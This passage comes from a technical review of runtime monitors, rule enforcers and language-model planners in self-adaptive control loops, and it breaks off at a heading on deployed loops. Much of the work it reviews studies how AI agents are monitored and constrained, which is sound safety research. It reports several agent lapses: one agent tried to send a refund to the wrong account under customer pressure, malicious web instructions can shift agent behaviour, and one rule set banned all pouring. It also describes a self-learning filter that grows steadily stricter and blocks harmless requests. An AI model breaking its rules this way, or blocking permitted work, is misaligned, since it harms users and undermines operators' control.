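If $S$ is the share of soft rules the agent obeys, the second condition is

$$\Pr\Big[\,\Box\big(S < 1-\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{\le k}\; S \ge 1-\delta\big)\Big] \ge p$$

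This is the bounded response property that engineers check with timed automata, except that it counts steps instead of seconds and only has to hold with a given probability. Suppose there are ten soft rules, with $p = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$. The agent may break one soft rule indefinitely. Once it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to breaking only one, and at most 5 per cent of sessions may contain a longer lapse.

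The definition is weaker than it first looks. It does not limit how bad a lapse may be, so the agent in the example could break all ten soft rules for a couple of steps. It also doesn't require stability, so an agent that breaks two rules on every other step satisfies the soft condition forever. And three steps take between half a minute and more than two minutes at the median speeds Kara and colleagues measured for agents.

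Bhardwaj also calculates the effect of correcting violations. Suppose the agent breaks a rule on 1 per cent of steps, and a follow-up prompt repairs 95 per cent of those violations in time. An unrepaired violation then occurs on 0.05 per cent of steps, so a 100-step session has none with a probability of at least $1 - 100 \times 0.0005$, or 95 per cent. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear expression is only a lower bound. If steps are independent, the exact probability after $T$ steps is $0.9995^T$, which still decays exponentially, though twenty times more slowly. After 2,000 steps it is 37 per cent, the same as for the uncorrected agent after 100. A loop with a 15-second cycle reaches 2,000 steps in a little over eight hours.

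Probabilities also multiply when agents work in sequence. If five agents each keep their contracts with probability 0.95, and each of the four handoffs succeeds with probability 0.98, the chain succeeds 71 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that one agent's failure does not make the next agent's more likely, but Bhardwaj warns that agents running on the same model may fail together.

### The drift bound

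Agents can also depart from their rules gradually. For example, a customer-support agent may begin formally and grow casual over a long conversation. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score between 0 and 1. The score combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with how much its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix recorded in sessions that followed the rules.

Suppose that drift grows by $\alpha$ on every turn, and that correction removes a share $\gamma$ of whatever drift there is:

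$$D(k+1) = D(k) + \alpha - \gamma D(k) = (1-\gamma)\,D(k) + \alpha$$

This is the simple loop from the stability proofs, with $\gamma$ as its gain and a constant disturbance $\alpha$. Drift stops changing when growth and correction cancel, so for $\gamma$ between 0 and 2 it settles at

$$D^* = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}$$

With a growth rate of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a correction rate of $\gamma = 0.2$, drift settles at 0.25. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.05 after one turn, 0.18 after six and 0.23 after twelve, and comes within 2 per cent of its final level after 18. Doubling the correction rate or halving the growth rate would halve the final level.

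Bhardwaj's theorem uses a continuous version with random noise:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $W$ is a continuous random walk and $\sigma$ is its strength. The noise averages to zero, so the mean still settles at $\alpha/\gamma$. To find the spread around the mean, Bhardwaj uses the squared distance from it, $e^2$, as a Lyapunov function. The average of $e^2$ shrinks at rate $2\gamma$ while the noise adds $\sigma^2$, so it settles at $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a typical deviation is about 0.08, and the theorem puts the chance of finding drift above 0.5 at any given moment below 0.7 per cent. The chance that drift passes 0.5 at some point in a long session is higher.

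The algebra is correct, but nothing about language models leads to this equation. It is a standard model for a particle pushed about by many tiny random forces and pulled back by a spring, and an agent may differ from such a particle in several ways. A malicious instruction in a web page can change the agent's behaviour in a single step. A monitor that prompts the agent only after a violation gives no correction while drift is small. The agent also reads its own earlier mistakes, so $\alpha$ may rise as the conversation gets longer.

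An engineer can estimate both rates by recording the drift score on every turn of many sessions and fitting a line to the change over the next turn against the current score. If drift rises by 0.05 on average when it starts from 0, and by 0.03 when it starts from 0.1, then $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.2. To learn how much of $\gamma$ comes from the monitor, the engineer must repeat the measurement with the monitor switched off.

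### The 1,980 sessions

Bhardwaj tested the contracts on seven models from six companies, all playing a financial adviser. The main experiment had 420 sessions of six turns each. In half of them, the agent's instructions contained the rules, a monitor checked every reply, and the agent got a second attempt after breaking a soft rule. The other half had none of these. Another 1,560 sessions, on four of the models, tested longer conversations, hostile prompts and contracts with parts removed. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged each reply against 12 rules.

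The paper also has a benchmark of 200 scripted records, with the violations marked in advance and no live model involved. The monitor found every marked violation. This confirms that the checking code applies the rules as written, but does not show how agents behave.

The table covers the four models that took part in every experiment. The compliance and violation figures come from the six-turn sessions, and the recovery and drift figures come from a second experiment with 12 turns.

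| Model | Hard compliance, with / without contract | Soft violations per session, with / without | Recovery | Highest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 6.07 / 0.00 | 100% | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% / 91.4% | 6.50 / 0.30 | 100% | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% / 99.7% | 5.23 / 0.00 | 50% | 0.144 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% / 83.8% | 6.83 / 0.20 | 17% | 0.264 |

Hard compliance here is the average share of hard rules obeyed per turn, which differs from the $p$ in the definition. Mistral Large 3 broke hard rules an average of 4.23 times per session, in about 36 checks. If those violations were spread at random, only about one session in a hundred would be free of them, so hard compliance of 88 per cent is compatible with a $p$ close to zero. The monitor logged hard violations but did not block or correct them, so the small gains in hard compliance probably come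 from putting the rules in the instructions, which needs no monitor.

Bhardwaj's headline result is that agents with contracts detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely". The agents without contracts had no detector, so they would have missed any violation. When Bhardwaj replayed their sessions through the same evaluator afterwards, it found only 0 to 0.3 soft violations per session. This conflicts with Bhardwaj's comparison of the contract to a new test suite that reveals existing bugs, because the replay would then have found about six. Either the contract made the agents break far more soft rules, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently. The violations are also suspiciously regular, at about one per turn for every model, which might mean that replies under a contract failed one particular rule almost by default.

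Recovery ranged from 17 to 100 per cent in the 12-turn sessions, but was 100 per cent for all four models in the experiment that removed parts of the contract. The guarantee depends heavily on this rate. If violations occur on 1 per cent of steps, an agent that repairs 17 per cent of them instead of 95 per cent has a 43 per cent chance of completing a 100-step session with no unrepaired violations.

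The same experiment casts doubt on whether recovery had any effect. When Bhardwaj removed it, soft compliance, drift and the number of violations stayed the same to every printed digit for every model. Only an overall reliability index fell, and recovery is one of its components. The monitor scores each reply before correcting it, which might explain part of this, but a correction that worked should still reduce violations on later turns. Separately sampled sessions should also differ slightly by chance.

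The drift results do not support the equation well either. Bhardwaj reports that fitted curves explain 49 to 75 per cent of the variation. According to the equation, drift should rise fastest at the start and then level off, but GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth and last. The claimed bound of 0.27 is just above the highest drift in any model's 12 turns, not an estimate of $\alpha/\gamma$.

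The checking code took less than 10 milliseconds per action, excluding calls to the judge and second attempts, each of which requires waiting for a language model to respond. Bhardwaj has a patent pending on the method and withholds parts of the implementation, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the tests.

### Rules that refuse an action

For some rules, the promise does not need a probability, because ordinary code can check each action before it takes effect.

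*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the web service, a rule could stop the agent (the response) when it is about to remove a server (the trigger) and processor load is above 60 per cent (the condition). Other responses are to ask a person, carry out a fixed action, or let the language model reconsider. Letting the model reconsider brings the uncertainty back, since it may still choose a bad action.

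Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that run code, control a household robot or drive a car. The code agent received 750 risky instructions and wrote programs for 422 of them. The rules stopped 333 of these programs, but human inspectors let 58 of those through as harmless. Most of the programs that the rules passed did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding these, the rules caught about 91 per cent of the rest.

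In the household tests, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. In the driving tests, the rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios, though the rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project on repairing traffic violations. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

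People wrote these rules after reading the descriptions of the risks the rules would have to cover. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that did worse on cases it had not seen, stopping 87 per cent of the risky code, catching 71 per cent of the household hazards and preventing five of the eight driving violations. One of its rules banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant, and another allowed a kettle full of wine on the stove.

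Some rules concern the order of actions. A shop's agent may look up an order, for instance, but only after it has confirmed the customer's identity. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules such as "before A, do B" and "after A, do B". It works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes a call to a tool.
2. Agent-C adds the call to its record of earlier calls, along with facts from the shop's database, such as who owns the order.
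3. A logic solver determines whether the extended record is consistent with the rules.
4. If it is, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can erase only the faulty part of a call and sample it again. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities this needs, so their models must regenerate the whole call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error and the agent continues without the call. The model's output is still random, but every call that reaches a tool satisfies the "before" rules.

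"After" rules are harder to enforce because Agent-C, like Soteria's monitor, can block an action but can't force one. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and the agent stops before closing one, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, leaving the file open. Unlike a shield, Agent-C also doesn't model what the managed system will do next.

In tests with simulated retail and airline customers, agents with Agent-C followed the rules 100 per cent of the time. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 77 per cent of the time and GPT-5 84 per cent, even though their instructions contained the rules. Claude tried to send a refund to the wrong account when a customer insisted. As with Soteria, the perfect score largely follows from the design, so the completion rates are better evidence. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 72 to 75 per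 cent for Claude and from 66 to 71 per cent for GPT-5. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, it rose from 26 to 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent under AgentSpec.

Robots add a difficulty because whether an action is safe depends on the surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, in which one module translates general rules in ordinary language, such as Asimov's laws of robotics, into specific requirements for the robot's current situation. Another module then produces a plan that meets those requirements. Designers set the rules before deployment, and the guard works with any language-model planner. Separating the two steps allows exact methods to handle the second, but the first still depends on interpretation. If the module misreads the scene, the robot will carry out a plan that is safe only under that misreading.

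### Predicting a violation

A check on each action can come too late when no single action breaks the rule. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is allowed, and so is each errand outside the kitchen, but the robot breaks the rule if it stays away too long.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, presents a monitor that estimates how likely a violation is and steps in when the risk gets too high. It first reduces each recorded run to a sequence of a few states. It then counts how often each state follows another to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

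Here is a small chain for the stove. In 84 recorded runs, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove on 100 times. It turned the stove off and finished 80 times, and left the kitchen 20 times. After leaving, it came back in time on 16 occasions and stayed away too long on 4. Let $x$ be the probability of an eventual violation from the kitchen and $y$ the probability from outside:

$$x = 0.2\,y, \qquad y = 0.2 + 0.8\,x$$

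The solution is $x \approx 0.05$ and $y \approx 0.24$, so the chance of staying safe is 95 per cent in the kitchen and 76 per cent outside. If the monitor intervenes whenever this chance drops below 90 per cent, it acts as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 70 per cent it gives no warning, because the chance stays above the threshold until the violation occurs.

The calculation works because each run ends. A control loop has no natural end, and if the forbidden state can be reached from every other state, the loop has a 100 per cent chance of eventually reaching it. For the web service, the monitor would have to calculate the risk over a fixed period, such as the next ten minutes.

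On simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the threshold and the response both made a large difference.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at the strict threshold was clearly better than stopping it late, below 30 per cent, because the completion rate was almost the same and half as many runs were unsafe. The strictest setting is safe mostly because the robot rarely finishes anything, a flaw it shares with a decision module that always chooses the fallback.

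Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun also ran the monitor on a driving system that contains no language model. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a violation, came with a threshold of 70 per cent, at which it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 30 per cent it raised no false alarms, but its warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios, and some of those are too short to use.

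With enough recorded runs, the method guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. This takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones. The tests used 30 for each, so the guarantee does not cover any of the monitors in them. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen states capture everything relevant. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after three errands than after one, a chain that doesn't count errands will underestimate the risk.

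### What a tested probability leaves open

These guarantees apply only to written rules. Bhardwaj points out that a contract with a few shallow rules will produce high scores however badly the agent behaves otherwise. The rules that o1 wrote for the code agent left gaps of this kind. When a rule was meant to protect critical configuration files, o1 sometimes listed only the files in its examples, so the agent could delete similar ones.

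A measured probability also applies only under the conditions of the test. While Bhardwaj was setting up the experiments, the cloud provider's standard content filter reacted to words such as "prohibited" and "violated" in the contracts and blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj switched to a less strict filter, so the results apply only under that one. A new model version or a different mix of users could change the figures just as much. ProbGuard itself changes the conditions by issuing warnings, since it learns its chain from an agent that receives none.

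Detecting rare violations takes more tests than most teams run. After 30 sessions without a violation, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that $p$ is above about 0.90. Showing with the same confidence that $p$ is above 0.99 takes 299 sessions without a violation. Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and can distinguish a $p$ of 0.95 from 0.90 in roughly 160 sessions. The paper compares this with 18,445 sessions for a fixed-size test, but that test estimates $p$ to within one percentage point. By the same formula, estimating $p$ to within 2.5 points, which is enough to separate 0.90 from 0.95, takes about 2,950 sessions.

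A control loop that runs every 15 seconds plans 5,760 times a day, so it needs a far lower failure rate than these. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one plan in 10,000 is bad, an engineer needs about 30,000 plans without a bad one, or just over five days of continuous running. The calculation holds only if the plans are independent and those days include the kinds of traffic and outage that cause bad plans.

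The monitor can also be wrong. A judge that wrongly reports a violation on 1 per cent of checks will flag about 30 per cent of sessions without violations if each session has 36 checks. A judge that misses violations makes $p$ look better than it is, and running more sessions does not correct the error. The risk is greatest when the judge and the agent are the same model, as they were for GPT-4o-mini in Bhardwaj's test, since a model may not recognise its own mistakes. Agent-C's solver doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on accurate database records. If the record of who owns an order is out of date, the solver will approve a call that shows one customer's order to another.

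## Experiments with language models as planners in adaptation testbeds

A language model can break few rules and still manage a system poorly, so researchers connect the model to a simulated system and compare the outcome with that of hand-written rules. Kara and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology made the most direct comparison of designs by putting the same models into the loop in two different ways.

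### The same models in two positions

In the embedded design, the model handles only the analyse and plan stages. Ordinary code first prompts it to decide whether anything needs to change and, if so, prompts it again for a list of actions. In the agent design, the model runs the whole loop with five tools that read the status, calculate the metrics, look up past turns, carry out an action and skip the turn. In both designs, a plan validator discards any action that would violate a limit of the managed system.

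Kara and colleagues used two simulators. The first simulates a wireless sensor network in which the planner sets each device's transmission power and routes. More power reduces packet loss but uses more energy. The second simulates malware spreading through a computer network, where the planner can cut or restore links. Cutting links slows the infection but leaves the network less connected. They tested Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Gemma 3 cannot call tools, so it ran only in the embedded design. They compared the models with expert-written rules, random actions and no action at all, and every planner had ten runs.

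On the sensor network, the agent with Qwen lost 6.5 per cent of packets, compared with 11.4 per cent for the expert rules, but used about 12 per cent more energy. On the malware task, both agents kept about 90 per cent of computers healthy, compared with 81 per cent for the rules. The network's density ended at 0.80 with the Qwen agent and 0.89 with the rules.

Neither the agent nor the expert rules did better on both energy use and packet loss, and the study doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The expert rules used the least energy of all the planners but had the highest packet loss, so their designers presumably cared more about battery life. Doing nothing gave one of the lowest packet losses but used the most energy, so low packet loss alone is weak evidence of good planning. Both the agent and the rules would exceed the 5 per cent packet loss limit that Shevtsov and colleagues set for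 their simulated campus network.

Kara and colleagues conclude that both tasks can tolerate the planners' delays. The median delay per turn was 1 to 9 seconds for the embedded models and 11 to 45 seconds for the agents, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the rules. But in the agent design, the simulation advances one step only after the agent has acted or skipped its turn, so the packet-loss and infection figures don't include the effects of delay. In a network that kept running, malware would spread during a 45-second delay, and late corrections would also lower the maximum gain at which a control loop stays stable.

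The abstract lists stability among the qualities to be compared, but Kara and colleagues later acknowledge that their metrics may not reflect it. They are right, because they compared averages over each run. A network that loses 3 per cent of its packets on one turn and 10 per cent on the next has the same average loss as one that loses 6.5 per cent on every turn.

### What the validator threw away

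The validator discarded between 6 and 90 per cent of the actions that the language models proposed.

| Planner | Sensor network: proposed per turn | Rejected | Malware: proposed per turn | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 4.5 | 0% | 9.4 | 0% |
| Random actions | 22.7 | 40% | 27.3 | 71% |
| Qwen, embedded | 3.3 | 6% | 9.2 | 44% |
| Ministral, embedded | 3.3 | 42% | 4.1 | 62% |
| Gemma, embedded | 2.7 | 60% | 5.5 | 77% |
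| Qwen, agent | 2.3 | 11% | 1.0 | 90% |
| Ministral, agent | 7.1 | 35% | 1.1 | 86% |

Most of the rejected actions broke a simple limit. On the malware task, the models often tried to cut a link when doing so would have left a computer almost or completely isolated. On the sensor network, Gemma's rejected proposals would all have raised a device's power above the maximum. The validator removed these proposals, which helps explain why Gemma's results were close to those of doing nothing.

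The agents' proposals on the malware task failed more often than random ones. The agent with Qwen had about one action accepted in every ten turns. At 11 to 45 seconds per turn, that left about two to seven and a half minutes between actions. The validator kept the network intact throughout, but a loop that acts this rarely cannot guarantee a bounded reaction time.

Surprisingly, both agents kept more computers healthy than rules that carried out nine actions on every turn. A few early cuts may explain most of their advantage, and the lower density suggests that the agents seldom restored a link. The rules may also be a weak baseline. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a log of when each planner cut each link could.

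Kara and colleagues suggest either telling the model why the validator rejected an action and letting it try again, or listing the permitted actions in the prompt. Retrying adds time to a turn that is already slow. Listing the permitted actions seems better for limits this simple, because ordinary code can check which devices are already at full power before calling the model.

### Two language-model planners on one web service

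SWIM, the simulated web service, allows a comparison with much stronger conventional planners. The planner controls the number of servers, up to three, and the share of responses that include optional content.

Donakanti, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Self-Adaptation in the Age of Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4 to SWIM in a loop they call MSE-K, which merges the analyse and plan stages. Every 200 seconds the model received the current measurements and a record of its earlier decisions, and it returned an action. In a 105-minute replay of World Cup traffic, the average response time stayed below 0.1 seconds, whereas with SWIM's own reactive rules it sometimes rose above 6 seconds.

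GPT-4 earned only about 71 per cent of the rules' score. It roughly followed its instructions, which put response time ahead of optional content, and gave up optional content to keep responses fast. SWIM's score also rewards that content, so the instructions described a different goal from the score. Kephart and Chess had warned about this kind of mistake. Donakanti and colleagues report a single run, and they had not yet used their planned verifier, which would check each action before execution, on SWIM.

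In POLARIS, by Pandey and colleagues, a fixed rule immediately adds a server or cuts optional content when the response time passes 0.75 seconds. Otherwise, a language model looks up similar past situations, tests an action on a predictive model of the service and proposes a plan, which a verifier checks against fixed limits. A second language model, the meta-learner, periodically reads the logs and rewrites the first model's instructions and thresholds.

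The table shows results on a different recorded traffic trace. CobRA plans with model predictive control, and PLA looks ahead and allows for the time a server needs to start.

| Planner | Late responses | With optional content | Average servers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reactive rules | 28.8% | 91% | 2.5 | 2,647 |
| PLA | 0.6% | 69% | 2.8 | 5,306 |
| CobRA | 3.3% | 89% | 3.0 | 5,378 |
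| POLARIS, GPT-5 | 6.2% | 95% | 2.8 | 5,445 |
| POLARIS, GPT-OSS 20B | 5.4% | 89% | 2.8 | 5,406 |
| POLARIS, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.0% | 94% | 2.7 | 5,294 |
| POLARIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 85% | 2.6 | 5,093 |

POLARIS consistently outperforms the reactive rules, but the evidence is weak for Pandey and colleagues' broader conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods, because that includes stronger planners. GPT-5 beat CobRA by 1.3 per cent, but two of the four models scored below both CobRA and PLA, and all four answered more requests late. The figures for CobRA and PLA come from an earlier study, so small differences in the set-up could explain a gap of this size. POLARIS does show that a language model with suitable support can come close to planners that need a mathematical model of the service, which is useful where nobody has built one.

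Much of that support is ordinary code. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, removing the fixed emergency rule raised the share of late responses from 5.7 to 12 per cent and cut the score from 5,273 to 4,581. The language model needs about 7.6 seconds to reach a decision, and the rule responds in the meantime.

Pandey and colleagues also tested POLARIS on a system that detects objects in images and can switch between several vision models. Compared with an earlier learning-based planner, POLARIS reduced the median response time by 27 per cent and the number of switches from 865 to 112, but average detection confidence also fell, from 0.729 to 0.688. The number of switches is one of the few figures in these experiments that bear on stability, because a planner can destabilise a loop by switching too often between rules that are each stable.

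### Where a stronger model helps

On SWIM, the choice of model made little difference. GPT-5 scored less than 1 per cent above GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model that ran on one local graphics card, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. With two controls to adjust and an emergency rule underneath, a stronger model has little room to do better.

Very small models need help. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, a 2026 study of temperature control, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen chose the right action only 39.5 per cent of the time before training. After training, it followed much the same path as the expert's rule-based controller. That is a good result for a small model, though the rules were already available and would have run faster.

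*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested language models on a load balancer, the program that distributes requests among servers. The experiments sent more than 180 million requests to fleets of three to nine servers, in which some servers returned errors. Without any controller, 95 per cent of requests finished within 15.6 milliseconds. With a language model controlling the load balancer, that time rose to 38 milliseconds for models with fewer than 3 billion active parameters and 40 milliseconds for larger ones, although median latency barely changed. The larger models had shorter delays than the smaller ones with three servers, but longer delays with nine. The controller's job is to keep requests away from faulty servers, so the added latency is only a side effect. Isolating a server sends its traffic to the others, which may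 be why the slowest requests got slower.

The strongest case for a better model comes from network defence, where the planner has to find out what is happening before it can act. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) had language-model agents defend a small simulated company network against an attack modelled on those of the DarkSide ransomware group. An alert starts the agent, which may run a limited number of searches on the network's records. It must then submit a report in a fixed format, naming a permitted action. Code checks the report and, if it passes, blocks the address it names.

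In 13 of 18 trials, a block confined the attack to the first infected machine and the attacker stole no files. In four trials the final answer failed the format check, and in one the agent filed a valid report that no attack had been confirmed. In all five, the attacker went on to infect seven machines and steal four files.

| Model | Contained | Failed the format check | Chose no action |
|---|---|---|---|
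| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |

One of the failures was close. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports along the way but left the report out of its last message, the only one the code accepts. That rule is reasonable, since an agent may have revised its conclusions after an earlier report. But rejecting a bad answer did not stop the attack, and the system had no person or fixed rule to take over when the report failed.

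The agents took 26 to 76 seconds from the first prompt to the block, not counting the time the alert took. Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 runs, but the providers rejected the requests for three of the six models because of retired model names and an unsupported setting. They exclude these runs as faults of the experiment, which is fair in a comparison of models, but an operator whose provider retires a model would still have no defence.

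All 13 blocks were on the attacker's address. Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the agents would block a legitimate service when there was no attack. Six successes in six trials of the same attack are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

Experiments in this literature often repeat each task only a few times. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, a 2024 paper by Zhiyang Zhang and colleagues, used GPT-4 Turbo agents to manage Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of many small services. It reports progress towards the third of five levels of autonomy, with each task repeated three times. Three passes in three attempts rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A later prototype, ServiceOdyssey, described in *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management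 through Self-Learning Agents*, learns how the same shop works by exploring it step by step instead of relying on documentation.

No experiment described so far used one of the strongest models of 2026 as the planner inside the loop. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that format errors will become rarer with better models. They are weaker evidence that delays will shrink, since GPT-5.2 was the fastest of the three models in PocketAgents and still needed about half a minute.

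### Loops that write their own rules

A language model can also work one level up and write the rules that faster code then applies. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, built a MAPE-K loop of this kind whose managed system is itself a language model. The loop has four steps:

1. A filter compares each request with the current rules and blocks any match.
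2. If the request passes, the managed model answers, and GPT-4o judges the answer before the user sees it.
3. If GPT-4o finds the answer harmful, the loop withholds it.
4. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a new rule for the filter, either a text pattern or an example with which to compare later requests.

Slater started each of five trials with no rules and sent 520 harmful requests. The loop wrote about 240 rules per trial, and on average 0.27 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer that reached the user. Slater acknowledges that the judge alone would have kept this rate low. The benefit of the learned rules is speed, because the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge about a second. In a separate test, Slater froze the rules after 260 requests, and the filter then stopped 68.5 per cent of 260 new harmful requests.

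The filter also blocked harmless requests, 4.4 per cent of them on average after a full trial. In tests with three other managed models, the loop wrote 46, 62 and 223 rules, and the share of harmless requests blocked rose with the number of rules, from 0.4 to 1.9 to 2.3 per cent. The loop cannot correct these mistakes by itself, because the judge receives only requests that the filter lets through. The loop also adds rules without removing any, although a person can switch them off in a control panel. Over months of attacks, the filter could therefore grow steadily stricter while the measured success rate, which leaves out wrongly blocked requests, stayed excellent.

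POLARIS has a related weakness. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, the meta-learner lowers the processor load that counts as dangerous from 90 to 80 per cent, so the planner adds servers earlier. If nothing limits such changes, a few more would keep spare servers running all the time. A permitted range for each threshold would prevent this.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* uses a model checker to verify the language model's rules before the loop uses them. Its tests used models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5. In the main example, a robot has to visit three places on a map in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and each move goes astray 30 per cent of the time. One of the language model's rules allows any move that leads closer to the next goal and cannot slip into the obstacle's path. The model checker calculates the probability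 of success in the worst case that the rules allow.

When a list fails, the checker's report helps the model repair it. One early list gave the robot a 19 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, below the required 70 per cent. The report identified the rule and the move that caused the collisions, and the model added a condition to exclude such moves.

Before each run on a new map, the loop checks its current list and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it tries the other lists in its library, and it asks the language model for a new one only if they all fail. On maps the model had not seen, its lists passed about 90 per cent of the time, against at most 77 per cent for decision trees and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than calculating a new strategy for the map. If no list passes, the loop postpones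 the run by default, which is possible for a robot waiting at a door but not for a web service in a traffic surge.

### Embedded model or agent

The case for the embedded design is that it was several times faster in the Karlsruhe tests and its token use varied less from turn to turn. POLARIS compares the same choice more cleanly. In one version, the language model decided when to consult the record of past situations and the predictive model. In another, ordinary code always supplied the same information. With all other components in place, the two versions scored nearly the same, 5,294 and 5,273. Without the meta-learner, the version in which code supplied the information did much better, 4,846 against 3,904.

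Adaptation may also work better when the language model does not set the parameters itself. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) simulated loneliness in a social network under different intervention policies. Average loneliness was 0.607 when a language model only diagnosed the situation and a fixed controller set the parameters. It was 0.687 when the model set the parameters itself, which was worse than under a policy that never changed.

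Evidence also supports the agent design. In the Karlsruhe tests, the agents beat the expert rules on one measure in each task and random actions on both. The comparison with the embedded models is less clear, because the embedded models' prompts included worked examples taken from the expert rules, while the agents worked from a general description of the task. Agents look most useful when nobody knows in advance which measurements will matter. In one PocketAgents trial, the agent grouped a web server's connections by program and port and found two going to the same outside address. One was normal monitoring traffic and the other was the attacker's, and the agent blocked only the attacker's. An engineer would have had to think of that search beforehand for an embedded model to do the same.

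When a few numbers describe a service's state, the extra seconds an agent takes bring little benefit. That time is more useful for investigating a fault, so a loop could reasonably use an agent to diagnose unusual faults and a fast rule or embedded model to handle the rest.

### What a short run leaves open

Donakanti and colleagues' loop made about 31 decisions in its 105-minute run. If the error in such a loop grew by 1 per cent with each decision, it would be 36 per cent larger after 31 decisions, which is easy to mistake for noise in a changing workload. After a day, or 432 decisions, it would be about 74 times its original size. A short run can therefore expose an instability that grows quickly but not one that grows slowly.

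Rare mistakes escape it too. Even if all 31 decisions were sound, the result would be compatible with about 40 bad decisions a day.

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a control system that gives each agent one of five permission levels, or "gears", from observing and suggesting at the low end to executing near the top. The paper proves stability and freedom from collisions under stated assumptions. It also reports 10,000 simulated episodes of a cell of three robot arms, with fault sizes taken from measurements of real arms. The system detected 99.6 per cent of anomalies, against 2.1 per cent for a single-agent baseline. Chance hardly affects a result from that many episodes, but the baseline is easy to beat, and the loop must also respond to the faults it detects. Even many short runs cannot show how the loop handles a fault that builds up over weeks, such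 as wear, unless the simulation includes that fault.

A further difficulty with language-model planners is that they change during a long run. In MSE-K, every decision adds to the history that the model reads on the next turn. Once the history outgrows what the model can read, the loop has to shorten or summarise it, so the planner works from different information on turn 1,000 than on turn 31. A meta-learner also changes the planner's instructions. The controller running the next day may therefore differ from the one tested in the first two hours.

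SWIM also replays a fixed workload in these tests, whatever the planner does. Real customers who get a slow page may reload it and add to the traffic, creating a second feedback loop that can turn a brief overload into a lasting one.

To test stability, an experimenter would raise the traffic once, hold it constant for several hundred turns and record every action. A stable planner would make a few changes and then stop, and the experimenter could read the settling time and overshoot from the record. Repeating the test with the planner's real delay, on a simulator that keeps running while the planner computes, would show how much the delay reduces the stability margin. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* already reports stability, accuracy, settling time and overshoot on SWIM for its predictive controller, which is based on control theory. Neither of the language-model planners tested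 on SWIM has such figures.

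## Records from deployed loops with and without learned planners

Operators sometimes publish accounts of how a loop failed in service, and one of the most detailed recent ones describes a loop with no neural network.

### A stale plan at Amazon

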